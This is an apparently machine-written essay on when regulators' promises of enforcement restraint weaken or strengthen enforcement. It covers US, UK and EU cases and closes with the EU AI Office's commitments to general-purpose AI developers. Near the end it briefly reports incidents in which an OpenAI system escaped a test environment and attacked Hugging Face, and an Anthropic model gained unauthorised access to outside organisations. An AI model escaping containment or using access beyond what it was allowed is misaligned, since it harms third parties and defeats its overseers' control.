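In practice, Ferguson has gone back to something like the 2015 test, at least for noncompete agreements. In April 2026 the FTC found that the pest control company Rollins, which owns Orkin, had used such agreements unlawfully. In a joint statement, Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador said the agency judges noncompete agreements case by case under a balancing test, which they described as an application of the rule of reason. The agency is therefore applying a test that its current policy statement rejects for standalone cases.

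In a speech on 14 September 2026, Meador called for more standalone Section 5 cases and criticised the 2015 principles for giving no concrete examples of a violation, as Ohlhausen had done eleven years earlier. He did not discuss the merits of the 2022 statement, although it largely matches his view of the law. Such cases may be slightly easier to bring because the statement has not been withdrawn, so a company could not easily claim that the FTC had kept its broader reading of Section 5 secret. But the company could quote Ferguson's narrower test in reply.

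### Two promises from 2026

In February 2026 the FTC promised not to enforce the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule against general-audience and mixed-audience sites that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age. The rule generally requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13, but a site that wants to check ages may have to collect information before it knows which users are children. To qualify, sites must use the information for nothing else, delete it promptly afterwards, keep it secure, and take reasonable steps to ensure their method is accurate.

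The promise has no fixed end date and lasts until the FTC either amends the rule to address age checks or withdraws the statement. The FTC did not claim that the rule exempts these sites, so a later commission could resume enforcement without reversing an earlier interpretation of the law.

Six months later the FTC took the opposite approach to discrimination, announcing that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims, which challenge practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody intended to discriminate. It also abandoned the theory that discrimination can itself be an unfair practice under Section 5, according to National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and “Unfair Discrimination” Theories*. In 2022 the agency had used that theory against Passport Automotive, a car dealer it accused of charging Black and Latino customers more for financing.

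Ferguson said that the FTC never had authority to impose disparate-impact liability and "will never do so again", as quoted in Mondaq's *FTC Abandons "Disparate Impact" As A Basis For Section 5 Claims*. A later commission would have to argue against that legal analysis to revive these claims. The FTC has also agreed to change some of the duties companies accepted in earlier settlements. A new commission could not restore those duties simply by withdrawing the statement.

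## When promised restraint weakens enforcement and when it strengthens it

Most of the FTC's statements required nothing of the companies that benefited from them. Other regulators have offered restraint in exchange for something, such as a confession, a payment or regular data. A good exchange can strengthen enforcement by revealing violations the regulator would never have found. But some exchanges have gone badly, including one between the EPA and the owners of about 13,900 livestock farms.

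### Expected penalties

A company deciding whether to break a rule has to consider the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. If the fine is $1 million and the regulator catches one violation in five, the expected penalty is $200,000. A company that cares only about money will comply if compliance costs less than that.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to this kind of model. If the regulator charges companies that report their own violations slightly less than the expected penalty, violators do better by reporting, and companies still have almost as much reason to comply as before. Kaplow and Shavell identified two benefits. The regulator does not have to spend money detecting the violators who report, and those violators pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

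In a hypothetical example, 100 companies are subject to the same rule. Complying would cost $100,000 each for 70 of them and $300,000 each for the other 30. The regulator normally inspects one company in five at random, and its inspections always uncover any violations. If it offers a reduced fine to companies that report their own violations, it inspects one in five of those that have not reported.

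| Policy | What the companies do | Violations the regulator learns about | Fines | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 70 comply and 30 violate | About 6 of 30 | About $6 million | 20 |
| Blanket forbearance | All 100 violate | 0 of 100 | None | None |
| Fine of $190,000 for companies that report and $1 million for the rest | 70 comply, and 30 violate and report | 30 of 30 | $5.7 million | 14 |

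Under blanket forbearance, every company saves the cost of complying, and the regulator learns nothing because it has stopped inspecting. Real companies also worry about private lawsuits and their reputations, so some would still comply, but the regulator would not know which ones. With the reduced fine, the regulator learns about all 30 violations, collects slightly less money and does fewer inspections.

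The reduced fine has to stay fairly close to the expected penalty. If the regulator cut it to $50,000, the 70 companies that now comply would find it cheaper to break the rule and report themselves, so the regulator would know about every violation but prevent none. The regulator also has to keep inspecting the companies that stay silent. If it inspected only one in twenty, the expected penalty for silence would fall to $50,000, and nobody would pay $190,000 to confess.

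Companies must also trust the regulator. A company that reports pays $190,000 if the regulator keeps its promise, but could pay $1 million if it doesn't. If the company thinks the chance of a broken promise is more than about 1.2%, it does better to stay silent. Lowering the reduced fine to $150,000 would raise that threshold to nearly 6%, but it would also tempt companies whose compliance costs lie between $150,000 and $190,000 to break the rule.

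### The farm agreements

In the model, companies know when they are breaking the law, but in the early 2000s many large livestock farms could not reliably tell. Their barns and manure lagoons release ammonia, dust and other pollutants. A farm whose emissions exceed certain thresholds needs a permit under the Clean Air Act, and two other laws require farms to report large releases of hazardous substances such as ammonia. Neither the farms nor the EPA had a dependable way to estimate a particular farm's emissions.

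In 2005 the EPA offered farm owners a deal. Each owner who joined would pay a penalty of $200 to $1,000, contribute up to $2,500 per farm to a national monitoring study, and let researchers take measurements if they selected the farm. In return, the EPA promised not to bring civil cases under the three laws until it published methods for estimating emissions or told the farms it could not produce them. Farms would use the published methods to work out which permits they needed and which reports they had to file. The EPA signed 2,568 agreements covering farms in 42 states, and it estimated that these included more than 90% of the country's largest farms.

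The EPA expected to begin publishing methods for estimating emissions in 2009 and to have farms installing any necessary controls by 2010. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Eleven Years After Agreement, EPA Has Not Developed Reliable Emission Estimation Methods* (2017) found that the EPA had not finalised any of the methods by May 2017. The industry had paid about $15 million, and researchers had finished monitoring in early 2010, but they had measured only 27 barns, lagoons and other sources. The EPA drafted methods for eight of the 36 planned combinations of pollutant and source, and in 2013 its scientific advisers concluded that it should not apply them beyond the farms in the study. By then the staff who knew the subject best had retired. The EPA reassigned most of the others and put the work largely on hold.

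The farms kept their protection throughout. The agreement required the EPA to end that protection for any type of source if it decided it could not develop a method for that type. The EPA had never made that decision, even for certain emissions from chicken houses, where its advisers had told it the data were inadequate. It also postponed its response to petitions from 2009 and 2011 for new regulation of livestock emissions, saying it needed the methods first.

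The EPA would have struggled to enforce these laws widely even without the agreements, because it had no estimating methods before 2005 either. But it could measure emissions at individual farms. Monitoring for a 2003 enforcement case showed that two large egg farms emitted 550 and 700 tons of particulate matter a year, above the permit threshold of 250 tons for areas with adequate air quality. The EPA gave up the option of bringing similar civil cases against the farms that joined. Because so many of the largest farms joined, it is difficult to estimate how many cases the EPA would otherwise have brought.

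The inspector general recommended that the EPA decide which methods it could produce, set public dates for drafting them, and end the protection for the rest. The EPA agreed. It could have made the same decisions years earlier under the existing agreement.

### Abusive financial practices

In January 2020, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made a promise that required much less of companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the bureau act against abusive practices as well as unfair or deceptive ones. A lender can act abusively by taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's failure to understand a loan's risks. The bureau said it would focus on conduct that did consumers more harm than good. It would generally not call conduct abusive if the bureau was already challenging nearly the same facts as unfair or deceptive. It would also generally not seek certain payments, including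 civil penalties, from companies that had tried in good faith to comply.

The bureau, under an acting director, withdrew the policy less than fourteen months later. The CFPB's *Statement of Policy Regarding Prohibition on Abusive Acts or Practices; Rescission* (2021) argued that the policy had failed to provide the clarity it promised, partly because nobody knew what counted as a good-faith effort. It also argued that bringing fewer abuse claims would give courts fewer chances to clarify what "abusive" meant. The bureau wanted to be able to argue in the same case that a practice was abusive or, failing that, unfair. It also wanted penalties to deter other companies and fund compensation for victims.

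In the expected-penalty model, the 2020 policy reduced the fine for companies that the bureau caught but gave companies no reason to come forward, because they could benefit without disclosing a violation. The question of good faith would arise only after the bureau had found a violation. The bureau's argument about penalties is therefore persuasive in principle. But the bureau published no count of the claims it dropped or the money it failed to collect, and the policy was probably in force too briefly for a useful comparison. The officials who criticised the policy also had different priorities from those who wrote it.

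The CFPB withdrew the policy with little legal difficulty. It said companies had no reasonable reliance interests because the policy gave them no rights. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Regents*, but a financial company, unlike DACA's participants, could claim at most that it had expected smaller penalties.

### Lower fines for British public bodies

In June 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, began a two-year trial in which it would fine public bodies only in the most serious cases and make more use of published reprimands. When the ICO fines a hospital for losing patients' records, the hospital has less money to treat those patients. The commissioner, John Edwards, argued that this punished the victims twice.

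The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) compared the fines it imposed with the ones it had proposed or estimated before applying the policy.

| Public body | Fine before reduction | Fine after reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | £500,000 | £50,000 |
| Tavistock and Portman NHS Foundation Trust | £784,800 | £78,400 |
| Ministry of Defence | £700,000 | £350,000 |
| Police Service of Northern Ireland | £5,600,000 | £750,000 |
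| Eight bodies that received reprimands instead | £15,664,856 | None |
| Total | £23,249,656 | £1,228,400 |

The policy cut the total by about 95%. This probably overstates how much the ICO gave up, because public bodies could have argued for lower fines before the final decision. The figures also include three cases that ended after the trial, including the one against the Northern Irish police. The Department for Education accounts for more than £10 million of the total. It received a reprimand for letting an outside company use a database of learners' records for commercial purposes.

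Lower fines did not necessarily weaken enforcement if public bodies took the reprimands seriously, and some did. After the ICO reprimanded the Department for Work and Pensions for failing to black out key information, seven of the ten central government departments that answered a survey reported changing their own procedures. Nearly half of 22 data protection officers in central government said they had improved processes or introduced new ones because of the policy. One told the ICO that public criticism was "much more significant than a fine".

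Officers elsewhere in the public sector were less happy. Several found it harder to get money or attention for data protection once their managers had less reason to fear a fine. One had avoided publicising the policy because staff who still expected fines were more careful. Some public bodies thought the ICO had stopped fining them altogether, and the ICO took 18 months to issue a fine that showed what kind of case was serious enough to warrant one.

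The ICO had concentrated its extra advice and meetings on central government, where the results were better. This suggests the advice and meetings helped, but central departments may also have started with larger budgets or stronger data protection teams. Edwards had said the policy should not be "a one-way street" and had expected public bodies to invest in data protection. The review found little clear evidence that they did. Whether a body was fined depended mainly on how serious its breach was, so investing more did not guarantee a lower fine.

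The rest of the evidence compares the trial with the period before it. The ICO issued 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, up from 39 in the previous two years, but the pandemic affected the earlier figure. The review could not attribute changes in complaints or reported breaches to the policy, and many of the cases the ICO closed during the trial concerned conduct from before it began. Edwards nevertheless decided to continue the policy and consult on when a fine would be appropriate, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner to continue with revised public sector approach despite mixed responses*. In the ICO's *Summary of responses to our consultation on the revised approach*, nine respondents opposed the policy and wanted tougher enforcement, including more fines.

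### Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

Companies that secretly fix prices or divide up customers are hard to catch because their customers may never notice. The US Justice Department therefore offers immunity to the first member of a cartel that reports it and meets certain conditions. Only one company can get this immunity, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The offer makes staying silent riskier for every member, even if the department hires no more investigators.

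The department revised this programme in 1993. By the end of 2007, companies' cooperation under it had led to scores of convictions and nearly $4 billion in criminal fines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen Decision* (2007). These figures do not measure what the programme added, because the department would have uncovered some of the cartels anyway. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller looked for the programme's effects in two decades of federal cartel cases. The number of cartels discovered rose around the time of the 1993 revision and later fell below its earlier level. Miller thought this fitted a programme that first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. His evidence is also a before-and-after comparison, though he derived the expected pattern from a model of cartel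 behaviour.

Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company that carried liquid cargo, tested the programme in court. From 1998 it had divided customers with two competitors, Odfjell and Jo Tankers. In early 2002 its top lawyer raised concerns, and the company told its staff to stop. It then applied for leniency and signed an agreement with the department's Antitrust Division on 15 January 2003. The division promised not to prosecute it for anything it had done in connection with the cartel before that date. The company promised full cooperation and stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to leave the cartel after discovering it.

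Stolt-Nielsen and its employees handed over lists of the customers that the companies had allocated among themselves. The division used this evidence to obtain fines of $42.5 million from Odfjell and $19.5 million from Jo Tankers, and executives from both companies went to prison. Without Stolt-Nielsen's help, the division could not have convicted any company in the industry.

But in April 2003 the division told Stolt-Nielsen it had evidence that the company had stayed in the cartel after March 2002. It revoked the agreement the following year. A trial judge barred the division from indicting the company, but an appeals court ruled in 2006 that courts could not stop the government from seeking an indictment. The company could use the agreement as a defence only after the government charged it. A grand jury indicted the company that September.

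Judge Bruce Kauffman (2007) dismissed the indictment in *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al* that November. He treated the agreement as a contract, but one that raised special due process concerns because people who make such agreements often give up constitutional rights. The government had to prove a material breach, and he read any ambiguity against it because it had drafted the text. He concluded that the company had not broken the agreement. The text did not mention March 2002, and the government had received what it bargained for, including evidence that incriminated the people who supplied it.

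The department did not appeal, and it said it had never tried to remove any other company from the programme since first adopting the policy in 1978. While the case continued, some people questioned the programme's integrity, according to vLex's *The High Price Of Leniency For Stolt-Nielsen*. Their concern makes sense in the expected-penalty model, where even a small chance of a broken promise can make confession a bad choice. Losing the case may have made the department's promise more credible to other companies, but Stolt-Nielsen had still faced more than three years of litigation after the department revoked the agreement.

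### The EPA's audit policy

The EPA's audit policy is close to the reduced fine in the model. It waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that report and correct their own violations. A company generally has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, and it must do so before the EPA would probably have found the violation anyway. The policy does not cover repeated violations or ones that cause serious harm.

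Researchers have found that companies report more of their own violations when they have reason to fear enforcement. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement measures such as inspections. Their later paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators moved inspections elsewhere. The study compared these facilities with others, which makes it better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. But companies chose whether to report, and the ones that did may already have been planning to improve.

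The EPA's policy of waiving part of the fine for self-reported violations has been less useful for finding serious pollution. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with ones the EPA had detected. The self-reported violations were usually minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. A company with a serious violation may not report it, for fear that lawsuits or fixing the problem would cost more than the reduced fine would save. A count of self-reports can therefore make the policy look more successful than it is.

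### The Upstart letter

The CFPB also exchanged restraint for information in its no-action letter to the online lender Upstart, whose credit model uses machine learning and unconventional data. Upstart wanted reassurance about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. In September 2017 the bureau's staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under that act. The letter covered only the model Upstart described in its application and lasted for three years unless the bureau renewed it, as the law firm Manatt noted.

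In return, Upstart agreed to share information about the loan applications it received, how it decided which to approve, and how it would reduce risks to consumers, according to the CFPB. Upstart (2020) said in its application for a new letter that it had reported every quarter. In 2019 the CFPB announced that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower, according to RegReport's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019). The CFPB cautioned that other lenders' results might differ depending on their applicants, data and models.

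The bureau issued a second letter in November 2020 that required Upstart to give notice before making significant changes to its model. In April 2022 the company said it planned to add a large number of new variables. The bureau needed time to study them, and Upstart asked it to end the letter instead, according to the CFPB. A long delay could have been expensive, since Upstart's partner banks had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion the year before. When the bureau ended the letter in June, Upstart lost its protection, but the bureau kept what it had learned.

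No direct evidence shows that this knowledge improved enforcement. The bureau learned how one lender's model worked and received warning of a major change to it, which could help the bureau examine other lenders. But Upstart also gained publicity by promoting the favourable results on its website, even though the bureau had said that the letter did not endorse any particular variables or methods.

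### Differences in design

These promises differ in their conditions, the information the regulator received, their expiration dates, their scope, and the regulator's right to reopen them.

| Promise | What the regulator received | What the promise covered | When it ended | How the regulator could reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm agreements | Small penalties, money for a study and data from 27 sources | Past and continuing emissions | When the EPA published its methods or gave up | By deciding it could not produce a method |
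| Policy on abusive practices | Nothing | Future enforcement against any company | No set date | At any time |
| Lower fines for public bodies | No guaranteed return | Breaches by any public body | After two years, but the ICO continued it | By finding a case serious enough to fine |
| Cartel leniency | A confession and evidence against other members | One company's past conduct | No set date | By proving that the company broke the agreement |
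| EPA audit policy | A report and a correction | The reported violation | No set date | By showing that the company did not meet the conditions |
| Upstart letters | Regular data and, from 2020, notice of major changes | One company's model | After three years, unless the bureau renewed it | By reviewing any change to the model |

A promise could fail even when the regulator received something in exchange. The EPA obtained $15 million from the farms for research, but it made their protection last until it had finished its own work, so every delay benefited the farms. The EPA could also avoid admitting failure by never deciding that the task was impossible. If the agreements had expired on a fixed date in 2010, the farms would have had a reason to press for a larger study or accept a cruder method. Upstart, by contrast, had to apply again when its first letter was running out.

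The farm agreements also allowed emissions to continue, whereas leniency and the audit policy mainly forgave violations that companies had to stop or correct. Forgiving a past violation costs the regulator a fine it might never have collected, but permitting a continuing one exposes people to further harm, so the regulator needs to be more confident that it will get useful information in return. The Upstart letter also allowed future conduct, but it covered only one company, and the bureau could monitor the results.

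The number of violators a promise covers affects whether the regulator can still threaten enforcement. When the Justice Department gives one cartel member immunity, it can still prosecute the others, and companies considering a new cartel can see the consequences. The EPA protected most of the largest farms at once, which left few similar farms it could bring a case against. These six examples cannot establish which feature matters most, because the more successful promises shared several features.

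A promise made in exchange for something is also harder to take back. The CFPB was able to withdraw its policy on abusive practices by publishing a notice because companies had given nothing in return for it. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had already used Stolt-Nielsen's evidence against its competitors, and the court would not let the division keep that benefit and also prosecute the company. A regulator can protect itself by specifying in advance what would end the agreement. The division, for example, could have specified the date by which Stolt-Nielsen had to have left the cartel.

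## How European law treats such promises and what the AI Office has promised

When the European Commission, the EU's executive body, publishes guidelines on how it will use a power, it limits its own discretion, and a company can ask a court to annul a decision that departs from them. US courts, by contrast, usually let an agency depart from a policy statement because the statement never bound it. The EU rule matters to AI developers because the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and has published several statements about how it will treat companies that cooperate.

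### The heating pipe cartel

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, stated the rule in a case about a cartel among producers of insulated pipes for district heating. The Commission had calculated the producers' fines under guidelines it adopted after the infringements. The companies argued that they were entitled to the Commission's earlier approach, but they lost the case.

In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the Court of Justice accepted that guidelines can have legal effects. An institution that publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them from then on "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion". If it departs from them, it may breach general principles of law such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations. The Commission's power to fine still came from legislation, but the guidelines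 set out the method it had bound itself to use. The Court has applied the same rule to the Commission's guidelines on state aid.

The Commission could still replace its guidelines. The judges held that companies cannot count on past levels of fines, because the Commission must be able to raise them at any time within the legal limits. It could even apply a stricter method to earlier conduct if businesses could reasonably have foreseen the change, and the judges expected businesses to take legal advice about that risk.

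Some of the companies had cooperated under a leniency notice, which offered lower fines in return for help. They could expect the percentage reduction that the notice promised, but not a particular method of calculating the fine or a particular final amount. Suppose a notice promises a 30% reduction and a company expects a fine of €10 million before the reduction, and so would pay €7 million. If a new method doubles the starting figure, the company pays €14 million, and the Commission has still kept its promise.

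The Commission therefore has less freedom than a US agency to make an exception in a single case, but it can change its general policy fairly easily. EU courts also do not strike down guidelines merely because they bind the institution that issued them, so the Commission avoids the American dilemma over binding statements.

### When an expectation is legitimate

A company that relies on a promise, rather than on equal treatment, usually has to satisfy three conditions in the EU courts:

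1. An authorised and reliable source gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances.
2. Those assurances would have led a prudent business to expect what the company expected.
3. The assurances complied with the law.

The first condition rules out most general statements of enforcement policy. A regulator that plans to act "proportionately" has not said precisely what it will do, and one that describes what it will "normally" do has left room for exceptions. The third condition prevents officials from using a promise to escape a duty that legislation imposes on them.

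Equal treatment is sometimes easier to argue because a company does not have to show that it relied on the guidelines. It has to show that the Commission, without an objective reason, treated it worse than a comparable company.

### The Intel case

The Commission's long dispute with the chip maker Intel illustrates another risk of publishing a method. In February 2009 the Commission published guidance on its priorities for cases where a dominant company shuts out competitors. It said it would normally intervene against pricing conduct only if that conduct could hamper a competitor as efficient as the dominant company.

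The test calculates the price such a competitor would have to charge. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 processors and the dominant company charges $100 each, with a $10 rebate on every processor if the customer buys all 100 from it. The customer then pays $9,000. If it buys 20 from a rival, it loses the rebate and pays $8,000 for the other 80, so the rival can charge at most $50 each to match the offer. If an efficient rival's costs are $60 per processor, it would lose money on every sale, and the rebate could exclude it.

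In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly over rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all of their processors from it. The Commission maintained that the guidance did not apply to a case it had already opened, and that it could find such rebates unlawful without testing whether they could exclude an equally efficient rival. It ran the test anyway and concluded that Intel's rebates could do so.

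The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the fine in 2014 and treated the test as irrelevant. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017 because the test had played an important part in the Commission's decision, so the General Court had to consider Intel's objections to it. The General Court did so in 2022, found errors in the Commission's analysis, and annulled the findings on rebates and the whole fine. The Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in October 2024. The Commission had meanwhile imposed a smaller fine for other payments, which Intel had made to delay or restrict products containing a rival's chips.

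The Commission lost because it had relied on a demanding test that it thought unnecessary and had applied the test badly. The courts did not hold that it had broken its guidance, but the guidance had made the test central to how the Commission explained its policy, and Intel could use the test to attack the decision. In 2023 the Commission amended the guidance to give the test a smaller role.

### The British rule

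British courts also hold public bodies to their published policies, and a person may not need to have relied on the policy or known about it. The Home Office's published policy was to presume that it would release foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences, but between 2006 and 2008 it secretly followed a different policy and detained nearly all of them. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the detentions were unlawful because officials must follow a published policy unless they have a good reason not to. The two claimants received only £1 each in damages, since the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under the published policy too.

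Four years later, in *Mandalia*, the same court considered the case of an Indian student who wanted to extend his stay. He had to show that he had held enough money for 28 days, but his bank statement covered only 22. Officials had an internal instruction to ask applicants for missing evidence of this kind, but they refused his application without asking. He had not known about the instruction, so he could hardly claim to have relied on it. He won because fairness required officials to apply their own policy consistently.

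A British regulator can still depart from its policy if it has a good reason, so the rule more often gives a company an argument about procedure and consistency than immunity.

### The Commission's promises to AI developers

Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose AI models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, to train it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Only the Commission can enforce them, and it does so through its AI Office.

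A developer can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. The European Commission and a board of member state representatives later confirmed that the code was adequate for this purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain its main commitments on enforcement. The AI Office would take a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourage informal cooperation while companies were training their models. For companies that follow the code, the Commission would focus on monitoring whether they keep to it. Other companies could expect more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office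 would know less about how they were complying.

The Commission also promised some allowances for the early years. It would take into account that outside model evaluators were still developing their methods, and it would give particular consideration to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk. Companies with older models would not have to retrain them to deal with past actions if this was impossible or disproportionately burdensome, though they had to disclose and justify the omission.

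The European Commission also made signatories a promise about the first year. On a question-and-answer page last updated on 20 July 2026, it said that if they do not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office will treat them as acting in good faith and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". On another page, the Commission used weaker wording, saying that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider these companies to have broken their commitments, and it made no promise there about violations of the act itself.

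### Delays in the act and restraint by choice

The Commission could not have fined anyone under these rules during that first year, whatever it promised, because the EU's legislators had applied the duties from August 2025 but delayed the enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. The table separates limits in the act from limits the Commission chose.

| Limit | Source | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
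| No enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | AI Act | Ended on 2 August 2026 |
| Extra time for models released before 2 August 2025 | AI Act | 2 August 2027 |
| Duty to consider code commitments when setting a fine | AI Act | No end date |
| No reproach for signatories that needed time to carry out the code | Commission | Ended on 2 August 2026 |
| Focus on whether signatories follow the code | Commission | When the Commission changes its guidelines |
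| Collaborative, staged and proportionate approach | Commission | When the Commission changes its guidelines |

The Commission gave up little by promising not to reproach signatories, since it had no power to punish them at the time. The promise could still matter if the Commission later opened a case and counted the months before August 2026 as part of the infringement. A signatory could then object that the Commission had promised to treat that period differently.

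The act also gives signatories a firmer claim to credit on fines than the guidelines do. In the guidelines, the European Commission wrote that it "may" treat commitments under the code as a mitigating factor. But the act's section on fines, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 101* page, requires the Commission to take such commitments into account. This duty does not guarantee a reduction, but the Commission could not remove it by withdrawing the guidelines.

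### Whether the guidelines bind the Commission

The guidelines do not bind developers, but they set out the interpretation on which the Commission "will base its enforcement action". That is close to the kind of announcement that limited the Commission's discretion in *Dansk Rørindustri*. Lawyers often describe the guidelines simply as non-binding, as the law firm Paul, Weiss did when the Commission issued them.

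A developer would have its best chance if it relied on a specific statement. If the Commission demanded that a company retrain an old model when this was impossible, the company could point to the passage on older models. A signatory that had followed the whole code could object if the Commission ignored the code and judged the signatory by an unpublished standard. The Commission would at least have to explain itself, although it retained the right to assess each case on its facts.

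The promise of a collaborative approach is much weaker because a court would struggle to say when the Commission had broken it. The first-year promise is precise, but the weaker version on the other page raises doubts about whether the assurances were consistent. The Commission might also argue that a web page of answers has less authority than guidelines it formally approved.

Following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the act. The Commission reserved that presumption for companies that meet harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that the code stands in for until they are ready. The Commission could therefore find that a company had followed the code but still broken the law. If it used the code to assess compliance in such a decision, the company could challenge how the Commission had applied it, as Intel did with the test for efficient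 competitors.

The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines. Developers would have little reason to be surprised if it did, because it said in the guidelines that it would review them as technology, markets and case law changed.

### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, powers that a spokesman emphasised in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

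The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which came into force slightly later, on 10 August, sets out detailed procedures for access to models, the choice of independent experts and a company's right to respond before the Commission fines it. The law firm CMS noted that an earlier draft allowed the Commission to demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model.

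The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

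In some requests, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, focusing on those that had not published summaries of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

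Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers had received no security request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The AI Office had therefore kept its promise to cooperate in at least this respect. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, after which the company risks a fine for failing to answer.

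The Commission at first declined to name the companies it had contacted, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Two incidents that summer had prompted concern, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. OpenAI's software had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

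Both companies received formal questions even though they had signed the code. But a request for information is a mild use of the Commission's powers. When Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared on 14 October, the Commission had announced no fine or restriction on a model.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents at all. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before releasing them. Four members of the European Parliament have argued that this leaves Europeans unprotected while companies test their models.

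An unnamed Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the official was describing a choice about enforcement or a limit on the law. A developer could hardly base a legitimate expectation on an unnamed official's remark, and a court would decide for itself what the act covers. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, has since claimed on the record that the Commission can enforce the act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market.

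The AI Office's resources may limit it more than its promises do. It employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act, considers this far too few. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders. The Commission is building its own secure testing environments, but it will still need access to the models.

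Some officials and experts also doubt that the Commission wants a confrontation with AI companies, most of which are American. In July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different EU law, which suggests that it is sometimes willing to confront such companies. The fine is weaker evidence of how the AI Office would treat a company that had signed its code and answered its questions.

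### A signatory has a serious incident

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion signs the code and releases an advanced model in the EU in January 2026. In March it finishes implementing the security measures the code requires. In September it lets one of them lapse, and in November attackers steal the model's weights. The developer reports the theft immediately. The Commission finds it negligent and considers both a fine of up to €300 million and an order restricting the model until the developer fixes its security.

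| What the developer could invoke | Against the fine | Against the order |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to reproach signatories in the first year | Helps exclude January to March from the infringement | No help |
| Duty in the act to consider code commitments | The Commission must consider them, but need not reduce the fine | No help, because the duty concerns fines |
| Promise to focus on whether signatories follow the code | No help, because the developer broke the code | No help, for the same reason |
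| Promise of a staged and proportionate approach | Weak support for a lower fine | Some support for discussing a milder measure first |

The developer's strongest argument about the fine comes from the act, which refers to commitments that a company has made. If the Commission had ignored the developer's commitments under the code, the developer could ask the Court of Justice to reduce the fine, though the Court can also increase it. The Commission could reply that the developer had stopped keeping the commitment that mattered most, and that the guidelines offered credit for commitments that a company had implemented.

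The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and the guidelines count the theft of a model's weights as one. The EPA's audit policy and cartel leniency programs offer companies lower penalties for coming forward, but an AI developer has no such promise and can only hope that the Commission treats prompt reporting as a sign of good faith. Without a promised reduction, a developer that expects to escape detection has less reason to report.

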